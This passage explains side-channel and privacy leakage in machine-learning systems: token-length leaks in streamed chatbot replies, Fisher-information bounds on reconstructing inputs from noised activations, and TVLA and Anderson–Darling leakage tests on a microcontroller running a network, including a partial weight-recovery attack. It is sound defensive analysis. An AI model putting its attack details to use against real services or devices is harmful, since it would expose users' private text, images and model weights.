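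Padding every packet to the same size hides the token lengths, but the number of packets and their timing remain visible. If the average token has five characters and the service pads each packet to 32, it sends an average of 27 characters of padding per token, compared with 15.5 in the random scheme. Batching several tokens into each packet hides individual lengths and leaves fewer packets to time, but the text appears in bursts. At 50 tokens a second, batches of ten delay text by up to a fifth of a second, and sending a 400-token answer in one piece means waiting eight seconds. Even then, the size of the answer is visible unless the service pads that too.

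### Limiting what activations reveal

A phone that sends activations to a server can't make them the same for every input, because the server needs them to finish the computation. But the phone can add noise, which can make it possible to prove a minimum reconstruction error for any attacker. *Bounding the Invertibility of Privacy-preserving Instance Encoding using Fisher Information* (Maeng et al., 2023) proposes using Fisher information for this purpose. Fisher information measures how strongly the distribution of an observation changes when the input changes slightly. If an activation changes by s for each unit of change in the input, and the phone adds Gaussian noise of variance σ², the Fisher information is s²/σ².

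Under the simplest bound, the Cramér–Rao bound, an unbiased estimate of the input has an error variance of at least σ²/s². An estimate is unbiased if it is right on average for every possible input. The bound therefore doesn't apply to attackers who use a denoiser, because a denoiser moves its estimates towards likely inputs. In the earlier example of a number with variance 4 and noise of variance 1, the bound is 1, but the posterior mean, 0.8y, has a mean squared error of 0.8.

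A version that includes the prior, the van Trees inequality, covers biased estimates too. If the input is Gaussian with variance v, the average squared error is at least

1 / (s²/σ² + 1/v).

For the same example, this gives 1/(1 + ¼) = 0.8. The posterior mean achieves exactly this value, and no amount of retraining can improve on it. But the calculation needs the prior, which nobody can write down for photographs, so in practice the defender has to estimate it.

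An average can also hide large differences between pixels. Suppose two independent pixels have variance 1, and the activations carry Fisher information of 100 about one and 0 about the other. The attacker can recover the first almost perfectly, with a squared error of about 0.01, and the second not at all, with a squared error of 1. The average is about 0.5, which sounds fairly safe even though the first pixel has almost no protection. Nor does a bound on squared error guarantee that the subject of a picture will be unrecognisable. The noise also reduces accuracy. Fan and Wang found that the level that stopped their attack made the chatbot useless.

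### How leakage tests work

Testing a defence against every possible attack is impossible, so evaluators often start with a general test for leakage. The standard one, Test Vector Leakage Assessment (TVLA), compares two groups of traces. In one version, the chip processes the same input throughout the first group and random inputs in the second. At each moment in the trace, the evaluator calculates

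t = (X̄ − Ȳ) / √(S²_X/n + S²_Y/n),

where X̄ and Ȳ are the groups' average readings, S²_X and S²_Y are their variances and n is the number of traces in each group. A value above 4.5 or below −4.5 counts as a leak. If the averages don't really differ, this happens by chance about 6.8 times in a million.

Mikulec and colleagues applied this test to a microcontroller running one unit of a digit-recognition network, with its 784 multiplications shuffled. They varied only the first pixel and recorded 25,000 traces per group. In one setting, t stayed within the limits at all 108,300 moments, so the network passed. They then used the Anderson–Darling test, which compares the whole distribution of readings instead of just the averages, and found leaks at three moments. Its threshold was set to give the same rate of false alarms.

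Three crossings are not strong evidence on their own, because with 108,300 moments and a false-alarm rate of 6.8 in a million, chance would produce 0.7 on average. Mikulec and colleagues therefore tried to attack the first weight, using the two moments that scored highest on the new test. With up to 50,000 traces, the attack ranked the correct exponent byte first. This byte gives the weight's rough size, in this case between 0.0625 and 0.125, but not its sign or exact value. The attack did worse with the two moments that scored highest on the standard test.

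The attack was easier than recovering an unknown byte usually is, because Mikulec and colleagues assumed that the weight lay between −0.5 and 0.5 and tried values in steps of 0.0001. That leaves only 14 possible exponents, so a random guess at the exponent would be right about 7% of the time. They also attacked only one weight. Still, the result is a reason not to rely on a passed test. One of the two leaks came in the last 0.2% of the computation, when the running total contains every product regardless of the order. Shuffling can't hide that total, which may explain the leak.

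A test can also miss a leak because it uses too few traces. If two inputs differ in average power by 2% of the noise's standard deviation, the expected t with 25,000 traces per group is 2.2, well within the limits of ±4.5. It reaches 4.5 at about 101,000 traces per group, and an attacker may collect more traces than the evaluator did.

Masking can make both the standard test and the Anderson–Darling test miss a leak for a different reason. In the one-bit example, each share has the same distribution whether the secret is 0 or 1, so neither test would detect anything at any single moment, however many traces it used. To detect the leak, the evaluator has to combine readings from two moments, as an attacker would.

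A neural network trained to tell the two groups apart can find such combinations without anyone specifying them. Mikulec and colleagues describe an existing method of this kind, which needs separate training and test traces and takes more work than a simple formula. If the network reliably does better than chance on new traces, the defence leaks. If it doesn't, a larger network, more traces or a different training method might still succeed.

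A failed test doesn't show how much of the input an attacker can recover, because distinguishing a fixed input from random ones is much easier than reconstructing a face. For a private image, a more direct test is to train a reconstruction network on traces recorded with the defence in place, then run the wrong-trace control described earlier.
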